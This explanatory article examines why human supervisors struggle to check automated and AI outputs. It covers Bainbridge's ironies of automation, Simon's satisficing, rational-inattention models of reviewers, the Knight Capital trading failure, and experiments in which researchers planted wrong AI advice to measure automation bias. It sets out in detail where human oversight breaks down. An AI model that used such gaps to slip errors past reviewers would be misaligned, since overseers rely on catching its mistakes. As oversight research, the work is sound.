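# The capacity problem in human oversight of AI

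## What the capacity problem is

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person monitors the system, checks its outputs and overrides them when necessary. Courts, police forces, banks and software companies rely on it, often as the last safeguard against harm from the system's errors. Oversight depends on the person being able to tell a good output from a bad one before it takes effect. The capacity problem is that the person often cannot do this, because the system handles more cases, weighs more variables or acts faster than anyone can follow.

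John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan named the capacity problem in 2019, but the argument behind it is older. It comes from industrial control rooms, where engineers let computers run the plant and kept a person on hand in case something went wrong.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what work remains for the human operator of an automated system. Drawing her examples from process plants and flight decks, she answered that the operator still has to watch that the system is running properly and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it is not. She thought that automation could make both jobs harder than designers supposed, which explains the "ironies" in her title. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which applies her argument to the discipline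 that studies people at work with machines, defines an irony in this sense as a solution that enlarges a problem instead of removing it.

Bainbridge argued that the human monitor has "an impossible task". If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than an operator could, on more dimensions and with more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look "acceptable". But the plant may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, so it is unclear whose answer should stand when operator and computer disagree.

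This is a strong argument, but it does not apply to every kind of checking. Some answers are much easier to verify than to find. A person who could never factor a very large number can still multiply two proposed factors to check them. The capacity problem arises where checking an output takes about as much work as producing it. For example, an official who wants to know whether a system correctly refused a benefit claim has to read the claim. The time and mental effort needed to check each output can cancel out the benefit of using the machine. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

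She also thought people could do the task under some conditions. If people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she wrote, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even where a more efficient technique exists. Whether people can do the task therefore depends on the computer's speed and methods, which designers choose.

She also noticed that operators need time with the process before anything goes wrong. Those who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only watched the automatic system lacks that picture, so if he has to act quickly, he has little information to go on.

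### Four problems in one

Zerilli and his colleagues applied these ideas to decision tools built on machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data. They identified four difficulties in Bainbridge's short paper and grouped them as "the control problem".

The capacity problem is that human processing power is limited. In high-frequency trading, for example, trades go through faster than any person monitoring them can follow. The attentional problem is that people struggle to stay alert. Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, wrote that a person watching a source on which very little happens can stay alert for only about half an hour. The attitudinal problem comes from people's beliefs about the machine. An operator who has seen a system work well for months begins to assume that it always will, and stops checking it. The currency problem is that people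 who no longer do a task by hand get worse at it, so the operator who must take over in an emergency may be badly out of practice.

The four authors expected these difficulties to make one another worse. In particular, they expected the capacity problem to add to people's tendency to overrate what a machine produces. They did not test this, but one possible mechanism is that a supervisor who cannot check most outputs will rarely find errors, so the machine will look better than it is.

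After drawing the distinction, they set capacity aside and, like most researchers since 1983, concentrated on attitude. Their remedies, chiefly a division of labour that leaves the person real work to do, address over-trust. On their account, over-trust arises with systems that are reliable but imperfect, and it goes away when a system is visibly poor because people watch it more closely. Distrust does not fix a shortage of capacity, because a reviewer who distrusts every output has no more time than one who trusts them all. An employer who warns staff about over-trust, or holds them to account for their mistakes, may change how carefully they check without changing how much they can get through.

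### Choosing with limited time

Bainbridge was writing about a particular kind of worker. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, had already developed a general theory of decisions made with too little time and information.

The "economic man" of the textbooks knows all his options, can work out what follows from each and ranks the results without hesitation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing him with a figure whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. The term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

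Simon used chess to illustrate the scale of the problem. From a position in the middle of a game, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal variations, and nobody examines them all. Simon cut the lines of play to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried by looking for clearly won positions and exploring only the moves that might lead to them. His other example was a man selling a house who decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers may come one at a time, and he may have to answer each before he sees the next. Since he can't compare them all and pick the highest, he accepts the first offer of at least $15,000.

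Simon called this satisficing. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, gave the general rule: the decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option should be, searches, and stops at the first one that meets it. An economist might reply that a sensible person goes on searching until a further minute of search costs more than it is likely to bring in. Simon knew the reply well, having shown in 1956 that one can write the problem that way. His objection was that the searcher would then have to estimate the costs and returns of further search, in a situation already too complex to calculate. (Any formal account of how a supervisor divides limited attention has to face the same objection.)

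Whichever side one takes, it can be reasonable not to check an answer when checking uses more resources than it saves. The statistician Leonard Savage, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. To satisfy the theory of perfect rationality, the person would have to compute the digit, which is a waste if the computation costs more than the prize.

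A supervisor reviewing a machine's output is like the house seller with an offer in hand. If the output looks good enough, the supervisor adopts it and stops looking for something better. Bainbridge used the word "acceptable" for what the operator could still judge, which is a satisficer's standard. This doesn't depend on any special trust in machines, since the same supervisor, under equal pressure, might also approve a colleague's draft without looking further.

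Unlike the seller, who can read the price he cares about, a supervisor who glances at an output sees whether it is plausible, not whether it is right. Simon had found a similar problem in a 1930s field study in Milwaukee, where two officials who shared responsibility for the city's playgrounds kept quarrelling over money. They agreed on the programme's aims, but neither could calculate what an extra dollar of maintenance or play supervision would achieve. So the public works administrator judged playgrounds as physical facilities, and the recreation administrator judged them as places where children play under adult guidance. Simon argued that when people cannot connect a goal with the actions available to them, they judge by a substitute goal that they can observe. A hurried reviewer may do the same by checking that the form is complete and the figure is within its usual range. This extends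 Simon's account to a setting he was not discussing, and experiments would be needed to establish whether reviewers behave this way.

### Too little time, or too little knowledge

A supervisor may be unable to check a machine's work for two different reasons, and Bainbridge's passage includes both. The first is that the supervisor could judge any single output correctly but has too many of them, or too little time for each. A loan officer with 700 ordinary applications waiting is in this position. The second is that the supervisor could not judge the output even with a whole week to do it. For example, a hospital might ask a doctor to confirm a program's finding that a brain scan shows Alzheimer's disease, years before the first symptom. If no specialist can see the relevant pattern, looking longer will not help.

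More staff or fewer cases will make up for reviewers' lack of time but not their lack of knowledge, because ten reviewers who cannot judge an output are no better than one. A different kind of evidence might help with the lack of knowledge, such as an independent test or a record of how earlier predictions turned out.

In practice the two gaps overlap. With an extra hour, a reviewer can look something up, call an expert or work through a calculation, so more time can supply some of the missing knowledge. And some of what looks like ignorance is a shortage of processing power. Zerilli and his colleagues remark that even a fully proficient software technician would be reluctant to work out the logic by which a neural network (a program loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain) generates its outputs. The technician knows what each arithmetical operation does, but there are too many to work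 through.

### When agreement is deference

When a supervisor cannot check an output, the easiest thing to do is usually to adopt it. Deference means adopting a machine's output because the machine produced it, without independently judging that it is right. Automation bias, a related term from research on aviation and industrial control, is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). A writer using a spell-checker makes an error of commission by accepting a replacement for a correct word, and an error of omission by missing a misspelling because the spell-checker did not flag it.

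Complacency is monitoring a system less closely because it has usually been right. It overlaps with automation bias, which shows up in what a person decides or fails to notice, and some researchers treat the two as aspects of a single phenomenon. But automation bias can occur without complacency, as when someone checks carefully, sees evidence that the system is wrong and follows its advice anyway.

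The override rate, the share of outputs that the human supervisor changes or rejects, does not reliably measure deference. One would expect a low rate from careful review of a good machine, but also from a reviewer who has stopped reading. Suppose a system makes recommendations in 100 cases and the reviewer changes 3. If she would have reached the same 97 answers working alone, there is no sign that the machine influenced her. If she would have agreed with it in only 85 cases working alone, then seeing its output changed her answer in at least 12.

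Even those 12 may not all be cases of deference. The output may have led her to notice a line in the file that she had missed, and she may then have judged for herself that the machine was right. Agreement is evidence of deference only if we know what the person would have decided without the machine. Researchers can find that out by having people write down a decision before they see the output, or by giving similar cases to a comparison group that never sees it. They can also plant outputs they know are wrong, provided that people working unaided usually get those cases right.

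When a system makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert, a supervisor who always defers to it will do better than one who often overrules it. Deference does harm when the system is wrong and the supervisor, whose job is to catch the error, follows it anyway.

### A review budget

Suppose a reviewer works seven hours a day, or 420 minutes, and a careful check of one case takes 6 minutes. She can check 70 cases a day. If the system issues 70 decisions a day, she can check all of them carefully.

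Now suppose the system issues 700 decisions a day. She can spend 36 seconds on each, or she can check one in ten carefully and let the other 630 through unread. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the system makes 14 errors a day. A random sample of 70 will contain 1.4 of them on average. If a careful check detects 80% of errors, she will catch an average of 1.1 a day, and about 13 of the 14 will go through. On about three days in ten she will find no errors, and may well conclude that the system is working well.

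In general, if T is the time available, c the cost of checking one case, N the number of cases and d the chance that a check detects an error, then under random sampling

share of errors caught = d × T / (c × N)

which here is 0.8 × 420 / (6 × 700), or 8%. The two gaps occupy different places in this formula. The shortage of time is the ratio T / (c × N), and ten reviewers instead of one would bring it up to 1, so that they caught about 11 errors of the 14. The shortage of knowledge is d. If the reviewers cannot tell a right output from a wrong one, d is close to zero and hiring does not help.

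The system's error rate does not appear in the formula. A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but the reviewer still catches the same 8% of them, so she finds one less often. At an error rate of 2%, she spends 375 minutes, most of a working day, checking for every error she finds. At 0.2%, she spends 3,750 minutes, or nearly nine working days. Her attention would probably lapse over that long a stretch, and the shortage of capacity then begins to produce the boredom and trust that Zerilli and his colleagues classified separately.

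Spending 36 seconds on every decision catches more errors than the careful sample if the reviewer detects more than 8% of the errors she sees. That is easy when errors show on the surface, such as a missing signature or an absurd sum. But she may detect none of the errors that only a reading of the whole file would reveal, and all 700 decisions will still carry a human approval. The example also assumes that she picks the 70 cases for the careful sample at random. She can catch considerably more errors if she has some indication of which cases are likely to be wrong.

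### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The reviewer in this example could at least delay a decision until she had looked at it, but the staff of Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had no such chance on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated and published the official account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

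Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to trading venues. In late July, it was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which the new type of order happened to reactivate. The function had once stopped sending orders when the customer's order was full, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how much had been filled and had not retested the rest.

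When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them for about 45 minutes. In that time, while processing 212 customer orders, the router obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is around 1,500 executions a second. A person reading one per second, day and night, would need over six weeks to read them all. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which the firm agreed to pay without admitting or denying the findings.

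Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions building up in one account when the market opened. Nobody deferred to the system, and the technology team began looking for the cause. But the account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen issued no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and was delayed and inaccurate when volume was high. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

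Speed only partly explains the disaster. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, although they had almost an hour and a half before the market opened. That was a failure of attention and organisation. Once trading began, however, even the most vigilant person could not have reviewed the orders one by one.

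A person could still have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, and they kept diagnosing the fault while the orders went out. Software could have disconnected the router sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked the limit to any control that would stop the trading, although it did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group. Bainbridge had written in 1983 that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

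## How a supervisor with limited attention decides what to check

Most supervisors, unlike the staff at Knight Capital, have some time to check outputs, but too little to check them all, so they must choose. Economists analyse such choices with the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. It assumes that a person's attention is limited and that she stops gathering information when learning more would not be worth the attention it takes. Sims accepted Simon's premise that rationality is bounded, but he still assumed that people optimise, an assumption Simon wanted to replace. If the theory is right, a supervisor who adopts an output without reading it may be making the best use of her time.

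### Buying information

Suppose a reviewer knows that a system gets 95% of its decisions right, and she has no reason to think the next one is unusual. Before she opens the file, she gives that decision a 95% chance of being right. She can accept it immediately, or she can first look for evidence, which will raise or lower that estimate, and then accept or override the decision.

In the theory, the price of evidence depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability μ is

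H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ)

Entropy measures the reviewer's uncertainty in nats. It is highest, at 0.693 nats, when both answers are equally likely. It falls to 0.199 nats when she is 95% sure of one answer, and to zero when she is certain. A piece of evidence can leave her less certain than before, as when a discrepancy in the file lowers her belief from 95% to 60%. On average, though, evidence reduces uncertainty, and the average reduction is the mutual information between the evidence and the truth. The model subtracts λ from the reviewer's expected utility for each nat of mutual information.

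Let a right decision be worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, derive the rule for this two-option case. She stops checking and accepts the output once her belief that it is right reaches

e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ))

and she overrides it once her belief has fallen to one minus that figure. If λ is 0.25, she accepts at 98.2%. Getting there from 95% adds 3.2 percentage points to her accuracy and costs the equivalent of 2.7. Going on to certainty would add another 1.8 points and cost 2.3, so she stops. If λ is 0.5, she accepts at 88.1%. She already believes the output more firmly than that, so she follows the system without checking.

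The threshold works like the house seller's acceptable price, except that the reviewer calculates it from λ, what she must give up to get information. The capacity problem enters the model through λ. When 700 cases share 420 minutes, every minute spent on one file is taken from another, so λ rises for all of them. Lack of knowledge is the extreme case, in which she can't get the information however much time she spends, and her belief stays at 95%.

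### A low override rate without deference

For a system that is right 95% of the time, the formulas of Boyacı and colleagues give these results:

| Price of a nat (λ) | Belief at which she accepts | Outputs overridden | Errors caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 3.3% | 65% | 98.2% |
| 0.30 | 96.6% | 1.7% | 32% | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 88.1% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

In 10,000 outputs the system makes 500 errors. At λ = 0.25 the reviewer overrides 332 outputs, 326 of them correctly and 6 wrongly, and misses 174 errors. She catches about two in three errors, but a manager who knew only that she agreed with the system 96.7% of the time might conclude that she was approving everything without checking it. Even a perfect reviewer would override only 5% of outputs. The same caution applies to the override rates researchers have observed among judges.

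Her checking declines quickly as her attention becomes scarcer. At a λ of about 0.34, the threshold drops to 95% and she catches no errors. A modest increase in caseload could turn a useful reviewer into one who always defers to the AI, and her override rate would fall by only about three percentage points.

A better system may not improve the final decisions either. Boyacı and colleagues prove that when the two kinds of error matter equally, final accuracy does not depend on the reviewer's starting belief, as long as she still checks. If the system's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, final accuracy with a reviewer at λ = 0.25 is still 98.2%, because she puts less effort into checking and catches only 41% of the errors. The combined result improves only when the system's own accuracy exceeds 98.2%.

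A supervisor can miss errors without being careless. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who concludes from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis and acts on it, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The doctor's belief was rational given the evidence at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer standard. It looks at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compares how often the person follows the AI with how often a fully rational decision maker would.

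### Free help that is incomplete

The systems discussed so far produce a finished decision, but Boyacı and colleagues mainly study a machine that assesses only part of the evidence. A person has to classify a case as good or bad. The machine reads one source of evidence perfectly and reports the result without using any of the person's attention. If the result is negative, the case is certainly bad. If it is positive, the case is more likely to be good, but the person still has to weigh evidence that the machine cannot read.

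A hypothetical loan officer has 1,000 applications, 100 of which deserve approval. She is short of time, so her λ is 0.5. Each application starts with a 10% chance of being good, but at that λ she opens a file only if the chance is at least 11.9%. She therefore refuses all 1,000 unread, including the 100 good ones. If a machine first reads the applicants' accounts and rules out 800, half of the remaining 200 are good, and the files become worth reading. She reads each one until she is 88.1% sure of her decision, and ends up with about 12 wrong approvals and 12 wrong refusals.

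The example illustrates all three main results. Overall accuracy rose from 90% to 97.6%, and Boyacı and colleagues prove that in their model it can never fall. But one kind of error became more common. The officer approved no bad applications before she had the machine, and now she approves 12. She also works harder than before.

A less hurried officer, with λ at 0.25, would have read all 1,000 files anyway. For her, the machine cuts the information she must gather by about half, from 0.235 to 0.121 nats per application. Yet in the model the machine can add to the effort of the people most short of time or attention, the ones an employer might have hoped to relieve. An employer who installs a filter and then raises the caseload could undo the benefit, because the officer's λ would rise with the caseload.

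Boyacı and colleagues also extend their model so that the machine can make mistakes, one kind of error can matter more than the other, and the person can distrust the machine. Their central pattern still holds, but a distrustful person who strongly expects good cases may now refuse more of them by mistake. The trust parameter ranges only from ignoring the machine to fully believing its signal, so it cannot represent a person who trusts the machine more than it deserves, which is what most worries people who write about automation bias.

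### When advice ends the search too early

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who receives AI advice, decides what else to find out, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final action separately from the effort spent on it. They prove that advice never lowers average quality when there are only two possible states of the world, whatever the payoffs and under a broad range of assumptions about how much effort it takes to gather information. When there are three possible states, advice can lower average quality.

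One example is a doctor deciding whether to treat her patients. Treatment is worth 3 for the 10% who are severe cases and 1 for the 30% who are low-risk. The remaining 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful, so its value for them is −3. Without AI, the doctor orders some tests. Her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient, and the tests cost her 0.244.

Then an AI system identifies the severe cases perfectly, and the doctor treats them. Treatment would harm two thirds of the other patients, and with the severe cases gone, finding the third who would benefit no longer justifies testing. She stops testing and treats none of these low-risk patients. The value of her decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300. The low-risk patients lose out, since the example's numbers imply that she treated about 44% of them when she worked alone. The doctor is better off because she no longer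 has to test anyone.

Chen and colleagues call this "concentrated shutdown". They find a related effect, "attention dilution", in a sorting task with three serious categories and one routine category. Advice that makes the routine category more likely draws attention to it and away from distinctions among the serious ones. The loss in their example is about 0.6%. Attention dilution cannot happen when all categories matter equally, or when there are only three categories.

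In this model, advice is therefore safe when the question has two answers or when all mistakes in a sorting task are equally bad. It can do harm when it settles one question and so removes the reason to investigate another. Wherever harmful advice exists, Chen and colleagues can construct a sequence of increasingly informative signals along which quality first falls and then rises, so more informative advice is not always better. These proofs show that harm can occur, using numbers chosen to demonstrate it. Finding out how often real advice has this effect requires experiments that record what people look up as well as what they decide.

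### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Paying a supervisor more for getting things right could make checking worth her while, but the more reliable the AI is, the more an employer has to pay to keep people vigilant. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, showed this in 2025, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their "human-AI contracting paradox".

A reviewer's effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, whose careful check takes six minutes and detects 80% of errors, would need $3 to check an output instead of approving it unread. Her employer pays a bonus for every final decision that turns out to be correct. If the system errs 2% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 1.6 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $187.50 to make checking worthwhile. At an error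 rate of 0.2%, it must be at least $1,875. The employer would pay the bonus on nearly every case, because nearly all the final decisions would be correct even if she never checked.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. When pay rises in proportion to accuracy and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Other payment schedules, such as a prize for near-perfect accuracy, may slow the growth, but the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

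The theorem covers only pay that depends on whether the final decision was correct, so it does not apply to a bounty for each machine error the reviewer corrects. At an error rate of 0.2%, the bounty would also have to be $1,875, but she would earn it only once in 625 careful checks, so the average cost per case would stay at $3. However, she would work for nearly nine days between payments, and most people would want extra compensation for such a gamble. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the outputs and paying a bonus for each one caught. If one output in 20 is planted, a bonus of $75 is enough, she earns it about once in 25 checks, and the AI's own error rate no longer matters. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell which outputs were planted.

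Employers may decide that none of this is worth the money. According to Wharton's account of Bastani and Cachon's work, a rational firm might delay adopting the better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures. Keeping a reviewer who no longer reviews would be even cheaper, and could look like oversight from outside.

The contracting models also leave out a limit on what pay can do: it can make a reviewer willing to spend six minutes on a case, but it can't give her more time. In rational inattention models, doubling the stakes has the same effect on what she checks as halving λ. But if her working day is fixed, raising the stakes on every case makes every minute more valuable, so λ rises too and offsets the higher stakes.

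### What the calculation leaves out

Simon's objection to optimal search also applies here, because working out which evidence is worth gathering is itself a hard calculation. A defender of the theory can reply that a supervisor can skip this calculation if experience has taught her roughly the right habit. But people learn from experience only if they find out about their mistakes, and an official who approves a wrongful refusal may never hear of it again. A habit that once worked may also fail when the system starts to receive a new kind of case.

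The calculation also needs an accurate starting belief. Suppose the reviewer at λ = 0.25 thinks the system is right 99% of the time, but it is right only 95% of the time. Her belief is already above her threshold, so she checks nothing and all 500 errors in 10,000 go through. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI's reliability by features of a task that matter for human performance. If they are right, such misjudgements are likely, because an AI may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard.

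Even people with a sound view of the machine may combine its information badly with their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies "correlation neglect", in which a person treats overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose a reviewer's reading of a file makes an output four times as likely to be right as wrong, and the machine's confidence, based on the same file, gives the same odds. If she multiplies them, she gets sixteen to one. At λ = 0.5 she needs odds of 7.4 to one to stop checking, so she stops, although the evidence supports only four to one and she should continue.

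The limited evidence supports part of the theory. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, which a rational decision maker would not do. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and "blindly followed" its recommendations, while those with a worse one stayed more alert. Less effort with a better system fits the theory, but the word "blindly" suggests that the recruiters were less calculating than the theory assumes.

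Blame can make a reviewer defer to the software even when she has plenty of time. Suppose her employer blames her when she overrides a correct output, but blames the software when she lets a wrong one through. Catching an error is then worth less to her than leaving a correct output alone. If it is worth half as much, her threshold at λ = 0.25 falls from 98.2% to 86.7%, and she stops checking the 95% system. Her override rate is zero, like that of the reviewer at λ = 0.5, but extra staff would not help. An observer who sees only the decisions cannot tell the two reviewers apart, but researchers could do so by giving people more time while keeping the stakes the same.

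### Who bears the error

Deferring can be the right choice for the supervisor and still be bad for the person whose case it is. The supervisor weighs her effort against what a correct decision is worth to her, while the applicant does none of the checking and suffers most of the harm from an error. At λ = 0.5, the reviewer follows the 95% system unchecked. If she valued catching an error twice as highly as confirming a correct output, which is reasonable when an error means somebody loses a home or a job, her threshold for deferring would be 98.4% and she would check. Her choice need not be selfish, because part of λ reflects the interests of other applicants, who wait while she reads. But her employer set the number of cases, and the applicants had no say in it.

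Average accuracy can also hide which people are at risk. Suppose one case in ten is unusual, and the system gets 99% of ordinary cases right but only 59% of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%. If the reviewer can recognise the unusual cases, she will check them even at λ = 0.5 and accept the rest. This is why Bastani and Cachon, according to Wharton's summary, prefer an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others to one that is uniformly reliable. If she cannot recognise the unusual cases, she accepts everything, and 410 of the 500 errors in 10,000 decisions fall on the 1,000 people with unusual cases.

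## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

To find out whether people recognise a system's errors, researchers plant wrong outputs among right ones and count how many people notice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an influential early experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, in 1999. They gave 80 students a simple flight simulation with a tracking task and a set of gauges that sometimes required a response. One group had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, but everyone could also see the gauges, which were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted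 it.

The unaided students had the same gauges and missed almost nothing, so the task was within a person's ability. The aided students either stopped looking at the gauges or looked and believed the aid anyway. Looking less often may have been sensible, since a reliable aid frees attention for the other task, but following a recommendation that the gauges contradicted is harder to defend.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

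In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They had all taken a 20-hour course on how to use language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and judge their answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had written errors into three of the six recommendations. In the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned to use errors that trained doctors could identify.

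In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap arose in the three altered cases, the doctors given flawed advice lost about 28 points on each.

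The doctors had more than twelve minutes per case and could use their ordinary reference sources, so they were under much less time pressure than a reviewer with 36 seconds. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. A doctor who gets nothing useful from a bad recommendation will score lower than a colleague who gets a good one, even if the bad one does not mislead her.

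Other experiments do include a comparison with unaided work, and they show that wrong advice can make health professionals less accurate than no advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of doctors working with AI, cites one in which Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI the clinicians were right 73% of the time, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations also reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

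Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

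*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could revise. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers planted no errors, but the system made some of its own. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%) and abandoned it in the other 17.

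How the physicians judged the citations seems to have mattered a great deal. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Like the Milwaukee administrators in Simon's study, they may have judged by what they could observe, since a physician can see more easily whether a source appears to support an answer than whether the answer is right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects other studies in which users took citations or a fluent style as signs of accuracy.

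The numbers are small, though, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random. Wrong answers with plausible sources may have been harder to reject even without them. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may also have judged its sources more favorably.

### Cognitive surrender

The doctors in these trials faced hard questions, so some may have followed wrong advice because they could not tell it was wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that most adults can check. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of addition shows that this is wrong, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

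In their first study, 359 people in a university laboratory attempted seven such puzzles. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles.

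When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and still reasons about the rest.

However, the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles where it was available, and people sought it on 52.8% of them. If the advice affected only those who sought it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations. Most of the others who followed the chatbot would probably have been wrong without it. The effect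 is still large, given that people could have caught the errors with simple arithmetic.

People with the chatbot also reported higher confidence, averaging 77.0% against 65.3% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. That would matter in oversight, because a supervisor who cannot judge an output needs to say so.

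### Does deference rise when time is short?

If limited capacity explains deference, people should defer more when they have less time. Shaw and Nave's second study comes close to separating the effect of too little time from that of too little motivation, because it varied the time and kept the rewards the same. All 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline. For 228 of them, each puzzle had a 30-second countdown, which Shaw and Nave expected to increase reliance on the chatbot.

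| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The first row shows that the limit was tight enough to hurt performance, but it did not make people consult the chatbot more or follow its wrong answers more often. It may have made them less selective. Without a limit they followed right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, and under the limit they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, but this change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

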